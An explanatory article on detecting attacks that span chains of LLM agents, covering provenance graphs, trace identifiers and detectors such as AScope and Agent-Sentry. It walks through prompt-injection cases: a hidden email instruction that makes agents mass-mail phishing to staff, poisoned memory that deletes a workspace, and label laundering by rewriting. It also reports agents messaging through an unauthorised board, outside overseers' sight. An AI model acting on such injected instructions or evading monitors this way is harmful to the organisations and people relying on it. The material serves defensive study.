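# Correlating security signals across AI agents that pass work to one another

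## How can a chain of agents do harm when each agent looks safe?

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it act, for example by querying a database, running code or sending an email, then look at the result and choose the next step. Developers often split a job among several agents, each with its own role and permissions, which pass messages, files and tasks to one another. When something goes wrong, the signs are scattered across the records of several agents, and each may look harmless by itself. A security signal is any observation that raises or lowers the suspicion of harm, such as an alarm from a filter, an unusual database query or a file access. Correlating these signals means judging whether observations from different agents belong to the same course of events.

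Security bodies have begun to treat this as a practical problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a case in which several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record incorrectly. Because each agent worked within a narrow scope and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to tell which component caused the error. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures in its top ten risks for agents.

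### Agents, handoffs and guardrails

The model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a program and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the program and returns the result to the model. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes tools as extending an agent through the programming interfaces of existing applications. If an old system has no such interface, an agent can use its screens as a person would.

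An orchestrator is an agent, or ordinary code, that divides a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. Shared memory is a store that several agents can read and write, so a note left by one agent can affect what another does days later. Some systems also create sub-agents while they run, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, so the list of participants may change during a job.

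A handoff occurs when one agent passes a message, file, memory entry or task to another agent, which then acts on it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a specialist agent takes control of the conversation. It excludes cases where a manager calls specialists as tools and keeps control of the reply. This distinction matters less to an attacker than to a developer, because text passes between agents in both cases. A handoff chain is a sequence of handoffs through which one agent's output can affect a later agent's action.

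A model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and attackers exploit this. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

The usual defence is a guardrail, a filter or classifier that checks one input, output or action. Developers can also require human approval for sensitive tool calls, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the run then pauses until a person accepts or rejects the call. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, tool guardrails run at every call of the tool they protect, but output guardrails run only for the last agent in a workflow, so they never check what the first agent writes for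 the second.

### How to score a detector

A guardrail can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The table shows invented counts for a detector that examines 1,000 runs of an agent system, 20 of which contain an attack.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

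- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.38. It stays low if either of the two is low.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold above which an alarm sounds. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless runs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an attack with a harmless run, and the attack scores higher in five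 of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. In a laboratory test where 500 of 1,000 runs are attacks, the same detector, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so its precision rises from 25% to 94%. Most published results on agent chains come from small laboratory tests of 2025 and 2026, so high precision there is a poor guide to precision in daily use. Small samples also make recall estimates unstable, since one more miss in a test with 20 attacks lowers recall by five percentage points.

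### One email and three agents

In *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) open their case for AScope, a system that judges whole paths of events, with a phishing example, slightly adapted here. A company uses a planning agent that reads incoming mail and assigns work, a data agent with access to the staff database, and a mail agent that sends messages.

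1. An email arrives from outside. Somewhere in its text is an instruction to collect the addresses of all employees and send them a certain message.
2. The planning agent reads the email, takes the instruction for part of its job, and asks the data agent for the addresses.
3. The data agent queries the staff database and returns the list.
4. The planning agent gives the list and the text to the mail agent, which sends phishing messages to the whole staff from the company's own account.

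A check at any single step would have little evidence of an attack. The data agent exists to look up staff records, it has permission to do so, and the request came from the agent that normally sends it requests. The mail agent sends internal messages every day. The incoming email is the best place to detect the attack because it contains the instruction, but a real business partner might also ask for a notice to be circulated to all staff. Cai and colleagues likewise observe that the database query, the calls between agents and the internal emails each resemble legitimate operations, and that their meaning becomes clear only from the complete path.

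The source is where the harmful influence entered the chain, a carrier is an agent that passed it on, and the actor is the agent that took the harmful action. Here the email is the source, the planning agent is a carrier and the mail agent is the actor. The data agent fits less neatly. It supplied a list that the attack needed, but it received only a routine query, which may not have contained the hidden instruction in any recognisable form.

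Audit logs can make this kind of harm harder to detect. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains that agent's wide permissions, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. The mail agent's log in the phishing example would be misleading in the same way, because it would name the planning agent as the requester and omit the outsider who wrote the email. Both examples are hypothetical, so they show how such harm can happen but are not evidence of how often it does.

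### What the interaction adds

The phishing attack may not have needed three agents. One agent with access to the mailbox, the database and the outgoing mail might have followed the hidden instruction just as readily. In that case, dividing the work among three agents made the attack harder to see but did not create it. When a failure happens in a multi-agent system, it is easy to assume that the use of multiple agents caused it.

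*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) organizes 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems. It distinguishes four ways that interaction between agents can relate to a harm. The table lists these four cases and adds variants of the email example to illustrate them.

| Effect | What it means | After removing the interaction | Variant of the email example |
|---|---|---|---|
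| Inherited | The harm does not depend on the interaction | The harm stays much the same | One agent with all three permissions sends the phishing messages too |
| Amplified | The harm is possible anyway, but interaction changes its likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact | The harm changes in size | One agent alone could mislead a single employee; with the data agent's help the message reaches everyone |
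| Composition-induced | The harm appears only when agents or steps combine | The harm disappears | The email does nothing until an agent combines it with an old note in shared memory |
| Structurally multi-agent | The harm concerns a relation among agents, such as collusion | The test loses its meaning | Two agents that should each review a mass mailing secretly coordinate their approvals |

The test in the third column is a counterfactual comparison. A researcher runs the attack on the full system, removes the relation in question, and runs the attack again with the same task and the same definition of harm. Since an LLM can respond differently each time, both versions need many runs. Suppose the phishing messages go out in 60 of 100 runs with three agents. If a single agent with the same tools sends them in 58 of 100, the harm is inherited. If it sends them in 15, the interaction amplified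 the harm, and if it never does, the combination probably produced it. (These numbers are invented.)

In practice, this comparison is harder to control than it sounds, because merging three agents into one also merges their permissions and memories and changes what a monitor can observe. A drop from 60 to 15 could come from any of these changes. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to vary one feature at a time where they can, and to report any others that changed with it. They also caution that interaction does not always make a system less secure, since the same design may raise the risk under one model or protocol and lower it under another.

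The test fails on collusion for a different reason. A company that requires two agents to approve a mass mailing wants two independent judgements. Removing one agent brings the collusion rate to zero simply because collusion needs two agents, so the result doesn't measure security. It also removes the protection that the second approval was meant to provide. To test independence, the researcher has to keep both agents and vary how they relate, for instance whether they can exchange messages before they vote. Even without collusion, agreement between agents that share a model or a source of information can be weak evidence.

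Few studies make the comparisons that these distinctions require. Among the 197 works, Yang and colleagues found 44 whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one of them test harms that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of the 21 compare the system with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds under the test conditions, but not whether it would also have succeeded against a single agent. Thirty-six works, including some of the 21, test harms for which a single-agent comparison makes no sense, and only 12 of them include a comparison that focuses on the relation. These studies give little support to any general claim that splitting work among agents makes it more dangerous.

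Investigators need the same caution after an incident. With a complete log of the phishing attack, they could trace the path from the email to the staff's inboxes, but they could not tell from the log whether the handoffs caused the harm or only transmitted it. The example as described fits either the inherited or the amplified case.

### When the parts really are harmless

The composition-induced case is the hardest for guardrails to handle, and at least one experiment has tested it directly. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies attacks made of two pieces of text, one in a user's request and one inside an agent that an attacker has tampered with. Each piece is meant to look innocent, and the harmful behaviour should arise only when the system happens to bring the two together. The study tested each piece alone, both together and neither,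 controls that most of the literature lacks.

Combining the pieces made the attack work, and the guard models tested, PromptGuard and several versions of Llama Guard, did not reliably stop it. Developers use these classifiers to screen messages by estimating whether each one is malicious. If the pieces are dangerous only in combination, it may be reasonable to classify each one as harmless, and a stricter threshold would mostly add false alarms. Arif and colleagues conclude that a defence has to account for how a system routes text and what it combines.

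The experiment supports a narrower claim than its summary might suggest. The paper describes activation by one piece alone as close to zero, but its results show rates of up to 0.5 for one of the pieces in some configurations, so the pieces were not always harmless by themselves. The tests used a simplified, probabilistic router instead of a real product's, and only one agent was compromised. An attack counted as successful when a reserved marker appeared in that agent's output. The result is presented as evidence that a class of vulnerability exists, and it does not show how often deployed systems would be compromised this way.

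A defender who holds the records of the planning, data and mail agents therefore has three tasks. The first is to recognise that an odd sentence in an email, a query for every staff address and a burst of outgoing mail are connected, even if none of them would justify an alarm alone. The second is to trace the activity from the mail agent back to the email, because switching off only the mail agent would leave the planning agent open to the next hidden instruction. The third is to avoid false conclusions. The personnel department may have sent out a genuine staff survey that morning, with the same query and burst of mail, and a method that links the survey to an unrelated suspicious email would report an attack that never happened. Even in a real attack, three agents may each raise an alarm over the same copied sentence, and those alarms are much weaker evidence than three separate observations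 would be.

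## How are the records of several agents joined into one?

A defender who wants to connect an odd email, a database query and a burst of outgoing mail first needs one record of all three. In the phishing example, these events are recorded in the separate logs of the planning, data and mail agents. Joining the logs produces a provenance graph. Its nodes are agents, processes, files and data, and its arrows show what influenced what, and when.

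### What to record at each handoff

The table shows a useful record of the handoff in which the planning agent gives the mail agent a text and a list of addresses. The entries are invented.

| What to record | Entry for this handoff | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Planning agent 2, mail agent 1 | Find the next log to open |
| Task | Task 881, part of job 880 | Separate this mailing from the day's other mailings |
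| Content or its fingerprint | The full text, or a hash of it | Recognise the email's text in the outgoing messages |
| Origin | Text from email 5512, addresses from the staff database | Tell outside text from internal data |
| Authority | General permission for internal notices, no human approval | Judge whether anyone allowed the mailing |
| Time | 09:00:09 on the planning agent's clock | Rule out causes that came later |

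A hash is a short string computed from a piece of content. Identical content always gives the same hash, and almost any change gives a different one.

In the opinion piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) calls for every agent to have a unique identity and a named owner, because shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to tell who acted. Goli also wants a policy layer outside the model to record why each action was allowed, including the policy version and any human approval. Without that record, an investigator may have only the model's own explanation, even though the model is part of what is under investigation.

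Refused requests belong in the record too. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes an agent that follows a hidden instruction to read a protected password file. The security layer blocks the call, but the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent then emails that fact to an outsider. A log of successful calls omits the refusal, so it contains nothing to link to the email. Chinaei's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), stores the refusal as a node and draws an arrow from it to the next tool call. That arrow is a guess based on timing, so it can make a harmless next call look suspicious or miss a leak that comes several steps later.

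### Carrying one identifier along the chain

The easiest way to join logs is to give every job an identifier at the start and have each agent copy it into its log entries. Engineers already do this for web services, where one click can set off requests to many programs. Each program records its part as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the span that called it. All the spans of a job share a trace identifier, and together they form a trace, the time-ordered record of the system's messages, tool calls and results.

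W3C Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines the format for passing the identifier along. An example of its main field, `traceparent`, is `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`. The parts are, in order, a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller was recording.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, has extended them to AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for each call to an agent, with fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, and the data source. These fields help establish which agents took part, but none records who authorized a request or how much the receiver should trust its content. A company can add fields for this itself, but another company's tools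 will not be able to interpret them.

The conventions also distinguish calls to a remote agent from calls to an agent in the same process. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces this distinction to version 1.41. Agents in the same process can share the identifier in memory, but a remote call has to carry it in the message, where software on either side can drop it.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, gave them the status "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. Existing software is supposed to keep using the older field names until an operator opts in to the new ones, so one company's logs may contain both.

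Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose documentation now reserves three keys in a request's metadata for W3C trace context. Whether the trace identifier gets through still depends on software versions. Version 2.x of the MCP package passes it on natively, but with version 1.x, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to patch private parts of the package to join a tool server's spans to the caller's trace. Adrian Cole has proposed that the Agent Client Protocol, which connects programs such as code editors to agents, recommend the same keys.

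In Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents from different makers, an identifier likewise joins the two sides' logs only if both sides forward and store it. Even then, a match has limited value as evidence. The identifier is a plain string that anyone who has seen it can copy. Two agents may also share one because they worked on the same job, even if neither read the other's output.

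### From separate logs to one graph

Where the identifier is missing, an investigator has to match log entries by their contents. A table might appear as "staff" in the data agent's log, while the database's log records a query on "hr.employees" by an account named "svc-data". The investigator has to establish that both entries concern the same table and that the data agent was using the account at the time. If four agents share that account, it may be impossible to establish which one was using it. Hashes help when one agent passes on an exact copy of a text, since the same hash then appears in both logs.

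Another difficulty is that the agents' clocks may disagree. If the planning agent sends its request for addresses at 09:00:04 and the data agent's clock is three seconds slow, the data agent's log shows the request arriving at 09:00:01, before it was sent. An analyst can estimate and correct for such differences by comparing the times at which messages were sent and received, because no message can arrive before it is sent.

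Vector clocks avoid the problem by counting events instead of reading the time. Chinaei names them as a possible building block for multi-agent systems. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the system and adds one to its own counter at each event. Every message carries the sender's counters, and the receiver keeps the larger value for each agent, then adds one to its own. For example, if the counters are listed in the order planning, data, mail, the planning agent reads the email at (1,0,0) and sends its request at (2,0,0). The data agent receives the request at (2,1,0) and queries the database at (2,2,0). No counter for reading the email is higher than the same agent's counter for the query, so the reading came first. If the mail agent sends a reminder before any message reaches it, its counters are (0,0,1). Compared with the query's (2,2,0), one counter is higher and two are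 lower, so neither event could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

Agent logs can also leave out what a tool actually does, so the graph needs events from the operating system too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, installed an add-on that was presented as a weather lookup tool but also read sensitive local files, sent their contents to an outside address and deleted local resources. A log of the agent's requests would show a weather query. The operating system can record the process that the query started, any processes started by that one, and the files and network connections they used. These records show that a process deleted a file, but not whether a user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document prompted it.

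Once the entries refer to the same things and are in a reliable order, each recorded influence becomes an arrow in a graph. The following graph shows the phishing example, and the table adds two harmless events to it.

| Time | From | To | What passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:55:00 | Shared calendar | Planning agent | Today's meetings |
| 09:00:01 | Outside email | Planning agent | Text with the hidden instruction |
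| 09:00:04 | Planning agent | Data agent | Request for all addresses |
| 09:00:05 | Staff database | Data agent | Address list |
| 09:00:06 | Data agent | Planning agent | Address list |
| 09:00:09 | Planning agent | Mail agent | Text and address list |
| 09:00:10 | Mail agent | Staff inboxes | Phishing messages |
| 09:00:15 | Newsletter file | Mail agent | Monthly newsletter |

An investigator walks the graph backwards by starting from the harmful action and looking for earlier arrows into the node that performed it. The mail agent acted at 09:00:10. The newsletter reached it five seconds later, so the investigator rules that out and follows the message the planning agent sent at 09:00:09. By then the planning agent had received the address list, the email and the calendar. The list came from the data agent, which had received a request from the planning agent and data from the staff database.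 The walk ends at the email, the database and the calendar, because they have no earlier arrows into them.

The origin field narrows down which of the three is the source, which the arrows alone cannot show. It links the text of the mailing to the email and the addresses to the database. Without it, every document the planning agent had read that morning would remain a possible source, and a graph with too many connections can make unrelated events look like one attack.

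### How a rewrite removes the label "untrusted"

A common safeguard labels content by its source, so that text from an outside email is marked "untrusted" and data from the company's own database is marked "trusted". Suppose the planning agent summarises the phishing email as a request to send a notice to all staff. The summary is new text written by one of the company's own agents, so if the label was attached only to the original wording, the mail agent will receive the summary without the "untrusted" label.

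Chinaei tested a case of this kind. An agent reads an untrusted email asking for a transfer of $50,000, passes it through a formatting tool, and sends the result to the finance department. A "flat" check tests whether the outgoing text appeared earlier in the agent's history. The text did appear, as the output of the formatting tool, so the check lets the message through. ARM's graph check follows the arrows back through the formatting tool to the email and blocks the message.

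ARM ranks data in five levels of trust. From lowest to highest, these are tool descriptions, output from untrusted tools, output from trusted tools, the user's input, and the system's own instructions. The trust of a tool call is the lowest level found anywhere upstream:

trust(call) = min { trust(d) : d is any data item upstream of the call }

By default, ARM blocks a call that falls below the level of trusted tool output. Rewriting the email doesn't help the attacker, because the rewritten text is still derived from the email.

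Chinaei tested the flat check and the graph check on three attacks: the blocked password file, the reformatted email, and a contact record with a trusted name but an email address supplied by an outsider. The flat check missed all three, and the graph check blocked all three. The complete set of checks took less than a millisecond. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Chinaei built each attack so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, kept the flat check deliberately minimal, and reports no false-positive rate. All three attacks involve a single agent, and blocking the contact record attack depends on someone having already marked the address field as untrusted. The test does show that a graph can represent routes that a flat history cannot, and Chinaei claims little more than that.

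The arrow between the email and the summary is the hardest to draw because it runs through a language model, and an outside observer cannot tell which parts of the model's input shaped its output. ARM's algorithm requires a list of the data behind each call, so a live system has to get that list from something else. A cautious system would assume that everything an agent has read influences everything it writes afterwards. This would not miss any untrusted source, but a planning agent that reads incoming mail all day would soon be unable to request anything. Chinaei discusses a trusted checker outside the model that could inspect a value and raise its trust level, but treats building one safely as an open problem.

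Another option is to ask the agent where each value came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds fields to every tool call for the agent to report this source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system removes these fields before the tool runs. Since an agent under an attacker's influence may report false sources, Agent-Sentry also searches the raw text of earlier untrusted material for each value. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but the same number appears in an outside email, the search finds the match.

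Agent-Sentry uses the reported sources to calculate an "untrusted hop depth", the longest run of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind a value. A value from an untrusted retrieval has depth 1 plus the greatest depth among that retrieval's inputs. A value from any other kind of source has depth 0. Suppose an agent reads an outside email, follows a link in it to a web page, and copies an account number from the page into a payment. The link has depth 1 and the account number has depth 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as a sign of a laundered injection, one that passed through several untrusted sources before reaching the action. But following a link to a genuine invoice gives the same depth, so one version of the system warns only when the depth exceeds the highest depth seen in harmless runs.

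Under this definition, a tool outside the untrusted category resets the hop depth. In the reformatted email example, the outgoing message would have depth 0 if the agent named only the formatting tool as its source. The search through raw text would catch a copied account number but would probably miss a reworded message. ARM's minimum rule keeps the label here as long as the graph contains the arrow. Hop depth is better treated as an extra clue about the route than as a replacement for the label.

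In tests on 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, each working alone in its own domain, the stronger version of Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of successful injections and let 96.4% of harmless runs pass. Hop depth is one of 17 features in that version's classifier, so these figures do not show how much it contributes. The results were worse for the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often uses values from issue texts and product pages written by outsiders. Treating an untrusted origin as proof of an attack would therefore stop much ordinary work.

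### A single graph for auditing

In May 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a broader graph called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists the components of a piece of software. One of its two layers contains what exists before a run, such as models, prompts, tools, add-ons and long-term memory. The other contains the outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations from the run itself. Arrows connect the layers when, for example, an action calls a tool or writes to memory. Other arrows connect agents that exchange messages or delegate tasks. Nodes and arrows carry security details, including the source, the trust level, whether a user confirmed the action, and whether the receiver could verify the sender.

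Building the graph takes four steps. The software first lists the fixed components from code and configuration files. It then turns logs of model calls, tool calls and file access into nodes for the run. Extra recording points inside the agent platform capture how the platform assembled each prompt and how the model's output affected later steps, which ordinary logs tend to omit. Finally, the software connects the nodes with arrows and attaches the security details.

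An audit starts at a suspicious node, traces backwards to an origin and forwards to the consequences, and then checks the path against a written rule. For a cascading failure, the audit checks whether the same faulty goal or context appears in more than one agent. Li and colleagues wrote one rule for each of the ten risks on OWASP's list for agents.

The graph was tested on OpenClaw, a platform for running agents, with GPT-5 as the model. One of the four scenarios has a planner and two executors. An attacker alters the goal that the planner sends to one executor, which adopts the wrong role and passes the altered task to the other. The audit detects that the message fails its integrity check, compares it with the planner's original goal, and traces the changed instructions from the first executor to the second.

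Li and colleagues report that the graph reconstructed the attacks in all four scenarios. They drew the scenarios from the same list of risks they had written the rules for, and they give no error rates. The evaluation therefore shows that the graph can represent these attacks, but not how often it would miss others or flag a harmless run. The researchers also compared Agent-BOM with nine other kinds of record and judged that only Agent-BOM fully answers all six audit questions, which they chose themselves. The design also assumes that no attacker can tamper with how the records are collected and stored.

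### Influence that leaves no record

Shared memory can put an attack's cause and effect in different sessions. In another of the OpenClaw scenarios, an attacker persuades an agent to store a command that deletes its workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and runs it. If each session has its own trace identifier, searching by the later session's identifier will not find the original input. The audit connected the sessions because the platform had recorded both the writing and the reading of that memory entry, and the command appeared in the same form in both records. Many systems record memory in less detail. Li and colleagues count shared memory and messages that agents process at different times among the hardest cases in practice.

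If an agent paraphrases an instruction when storing it, the hash changes and a search for the original phrase finds nothing, so matching exact text can't connect the two records. A recorded link between the texts would preserve the connection, but the connection would then depend entirely on that link. A model asked to compare the texts might detect the similarity, but that wouldn't prove one came from the other, because two people can ask for the same thing independently.

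Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody records. Goli cites an independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. A graph built only from the approved channels would have shown these agents working separately. The operating system's network records might show that they all contacted the same server, but not necessarily what they told one another.

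Other companies' systems create a similar gap even when everyone follows the rules. If the planning agent buys a translation from a supplier's agent, the supplier can store the trace identifier with its own records, but those records stay with the supplier. The buyer's graph then contains only the request and the answer. A hidden instruction that entered through the supplier's glossary would appear to start with the supplier's agent.

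### How much should a company keep?

Fuller records close some of these gaps, but they also contain the material that attackers want. A complete log of the phishing example would include the text of private emails and the whole staff list. OpenTelemetry records messages and system instructions only when a company opts in, so one that keeps the default settings can see which agent called which but not the text that passed between them.

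Storing hashes instead of text reduces the exposure, but hashes match only when the text is an exact copy. They also protect short or predictable values poorly. Anyone who obtains the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches, unless the company mixes a secret key into the calculation.

Storage grows quickly because an agent often sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 characters. Storing the full input at every step takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million characters. Storing each addition once and referring back to it takes 100,000. Keeping only a sample of runs saves more space but can leave the combined record of a run incomplete. If three agents each independently keep their records for a random 10% of runs, 0.1% of runs will have a complete record. If the two later agents follow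 the first agent's choice, which the flag in `traceparent` makes possible, 10% of runs will.

How much a company records about an agent should depend on the agent's own risk and on which other agents can act on its output. Goli suggests matching the amount of recording to the risk, with less for an agent that summarises public documents and more for one that can move money or send external messages. That is sensible for an agent working alone, but in a chain, the agent with few permissions may be the one that reads a hostile email. If the company records little of what that agent does, it will have the least evidence at the point where the attack came in.

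## How is a whole chain judged instead of each step?

A joined graph shows what influenced what, but it does not distinguish an attack from routine work. In the phishing example, almost every arrow stands for something the agents do every day. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an alert about one suspicious process also cannot establish whether a legitimate request, an adversarial prompt or a model's own mistake triggered the action.

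Researchers have tried two ways of judging a whole chain. Some score complete paths through the graph, so that a query for staff addresses is scored together with the email before it and the mass mailing after it. Others study the pattern of communication and look for an agent or connection that does not fit. Almost all the evidence comes from attacks that researchers built or simulated themselves.

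### How AScope scores a path

AScope, the system behind the phishing example, calculates which paths are most suspicious and then has a language model judge them. The calculation starts from the sensitive items in each event, such as passwords, addresses or shell commands, which a language model extracts using a fixed list of categories. Cai and colleagues assigned risk values to sample records by hand and averaged them, which gave base scores of 0.96 for passwords, 0.93 for keys, 0.68 for contact details and 0.57 for network settings. Cues in the surrounding text, such as the path of a protected file or an outside destination, raise an item's score.

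The weight of an event is then:

w(event) = (sum of its items' scores) × (weight of the operation) × (1 + β if the destination is untrusted, otherwise 1)

The operation weight is 0.31 for a call or reply between agents, 0.57 for starting or ending a process, 0.79 for reading or writing a file, and 0.78 for sending or receiving over the network. A password that one agent passes to another has a weight of 0.96 × 0.31, or 0.30. If a process sends the same password to an unknown server and the penalty β is 0.5 (an invented value), the weight is 0.96 × 0.78 × 1.5, or 1.12. Handoffs therefore add little to a path's score, which depends mainly on what happens to files and network connections.

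The formula gives no weight to an event with no extracted items, whatever the operation, and extraction is far from complete. Of the four models that Cai and colleagues tried with their category list, the best found 58.8% of the sensitive items. The number of items also strongly affects the weight. Reading a file with 500 staff addresses weighs 500 × 0.68 × 0.79, or about 269, which is far more than the weight for the stolen password. Reading the same file for a genuine staff survey would get the same weight.

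To score a path, AScope adds up the weights of its events and discounts the older ones:

score(path) = sum of γ^age × w(event)

An event's age is the time between it and the last event on the path, and γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The table applies the formula to a fast and a slow version of the phishing attack, with invented weights and a γ of 0.95.

| Event | Weight | Age in fast attack | Adds | Age in slow attack | Adds |
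|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email arrives | 2 | 20 | 0.72 | 200 | 0.00 |
| Query for staff addresses | 3 | 10 | 1.80 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Mass mailing | 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Path score | | | about 7.5 | | about 5.0 |

Both versions contain the same three events, but the early ones add almost nothing to the slow attack's score. At this γ, an event's contribution halves about every 13.5 units of time. An attacker could therefore lower the score by planting an instruction in shared memory and waiting. Setting γ to 1 would give both versions a score of 10, but an agent that runs for months would then build up a high score from ordinary work. Cai and colleagues do not report which γ they used or their unit of time, so it is unclear how slow an attack would have to be to benefit.

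The discount affects only which paths reach the language model, so it does less damage than a reader might infer from the table. If a path ranks high because of its last event, the model still receives its early events intact. A slow attack is most likely to be missed if its last step is unremarkable or if busier paths outrank it.

### What the supervisor model checks

A language model called the supervisor judges the selected paths. It applies three checks and returns a yes or no with a short statement of the evidence.

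- **Intent:** Do the actions fit the task? AScope derives the permitted goals, resources and limits once per session, from the user's request and the agent's declared plan.
- **Data flow:** Does the path carry sensitive data to an untrusted destination? An item counts as sensitive if its score is at least 0.7.
- **Privilege:** Does something with low privileges direct something with higher ones? A model estimates the privilege level of each node.

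The phishing example would be hard for the data-flow check to catch. The messages go to the company's own staff, so there may be no untrusted destination, and the base score for contact details is just under 0.7. Detection would then depend mostly on the intent check, but if the planning agent reads the hostile email before it declares its plan, the plan may already include the mailing. The privilege check could flag the path because an outsider's text led to a query in the staff database. But it could also flag normal work in any system where a planner with few permissions delegates to specialists with more.

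An earlier version of AScope, called MAScope, had a different third check. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this check, which tests whether each agent kept to its role. A data-fetching agent that runs scripts, for example, would fail it. The check works only if someone has defined the roles. AScope's privilege check doesn't need defined roles but relies on a model's estimate instead.

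Wei and colleagues demonstrated MAScope on one attack. A web agent downloads a configuration document, and a code agent uses it to update a script. The document leads the code agent to add commands that send a private login key to an outside server, and an executor agent then runs the script. MAScope connected the download to the changed script and the outgoing key, and raised alarms for both intent and data flow. The demonstration includes no error rates.

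### Ten attacks built for the test

Cai and colleagues later built ten attacks across five applications, using LangGraph, a toolkit for multi-agent software. They based the attacks on OWASP's list of risks for agents and marked by hand the 72 nodes and 23 paths that belonged to them. AScope flagged 57 nodes, 55 of them correctly, and missed 17. It did less well on complete paths, finding 13 of the 23 and reporting three wrong ones, for an F1 of 66.7%.

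AScope found at least one attack path in every scenario, but it found all of the paths in only one scenario. When several paths run through the same node, AScope may merge them into one, so some of the misses reflect how the researchers counted paths. Finding one path per attack is enough to raise an alarm but may not be enough for the clean-up, since a missed path can leave a compromised agent in service.

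The table compares how well different methods identified the attack nodes. Three of its rows show AScope with one component removed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AScope | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Without the supervisor's analysis of paths | 90.9% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Without extraction of sensitive items | 55.9% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Without the graph | 23.1% | 20.8% | 21.9% |
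| Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model | 43.1% | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| G-Safeguard, a graph-based detector | 6.5% | 19.1% | 9.5% |

Removing the graph lowered the scores by far the most. Cai and colleagues report the same three figures for a separate baseline, VanillaGPT, which applies the supervisor's rules and model to the raw logs, so the two results look like one experiment and shouldn't count as independent support. Part of the drop may also come from the task format, because picking seven or so nodes out of the roughly 2,000 log entries in each scenario is harder than judging a few short paths. Still, the fall from 85.3% to 21.9% is large enough to show that organising the records helped on these scenarios, while the supervisor's analysis added only seven points.

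These ten scenarios show that AScope can reconstruct much of an attack of a kind its designers anticipated. They cannot provide a false-positive rate for whole runs, because every scenario contains an attack. Nodes from the same attack are not independent tests, so the effective sample is smaller than 72. Five scenarios gave identical node results, with five of seven nodes found and no false ones, so they may share much of their structure. Cai and colleagues set the weights and the sensitivity threshold on separate records, which guards against tuning to the test. But one team produced both sets of records, so the test shows little about how AScope would handle another company's agents.

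AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to process one scenario, depending on the model, and spent most of that time extracting sensitive items. That is fast enough for an investigation, but usually too slow for a company to hold back each email until AScope has judged it.

### The same method without operating-system records

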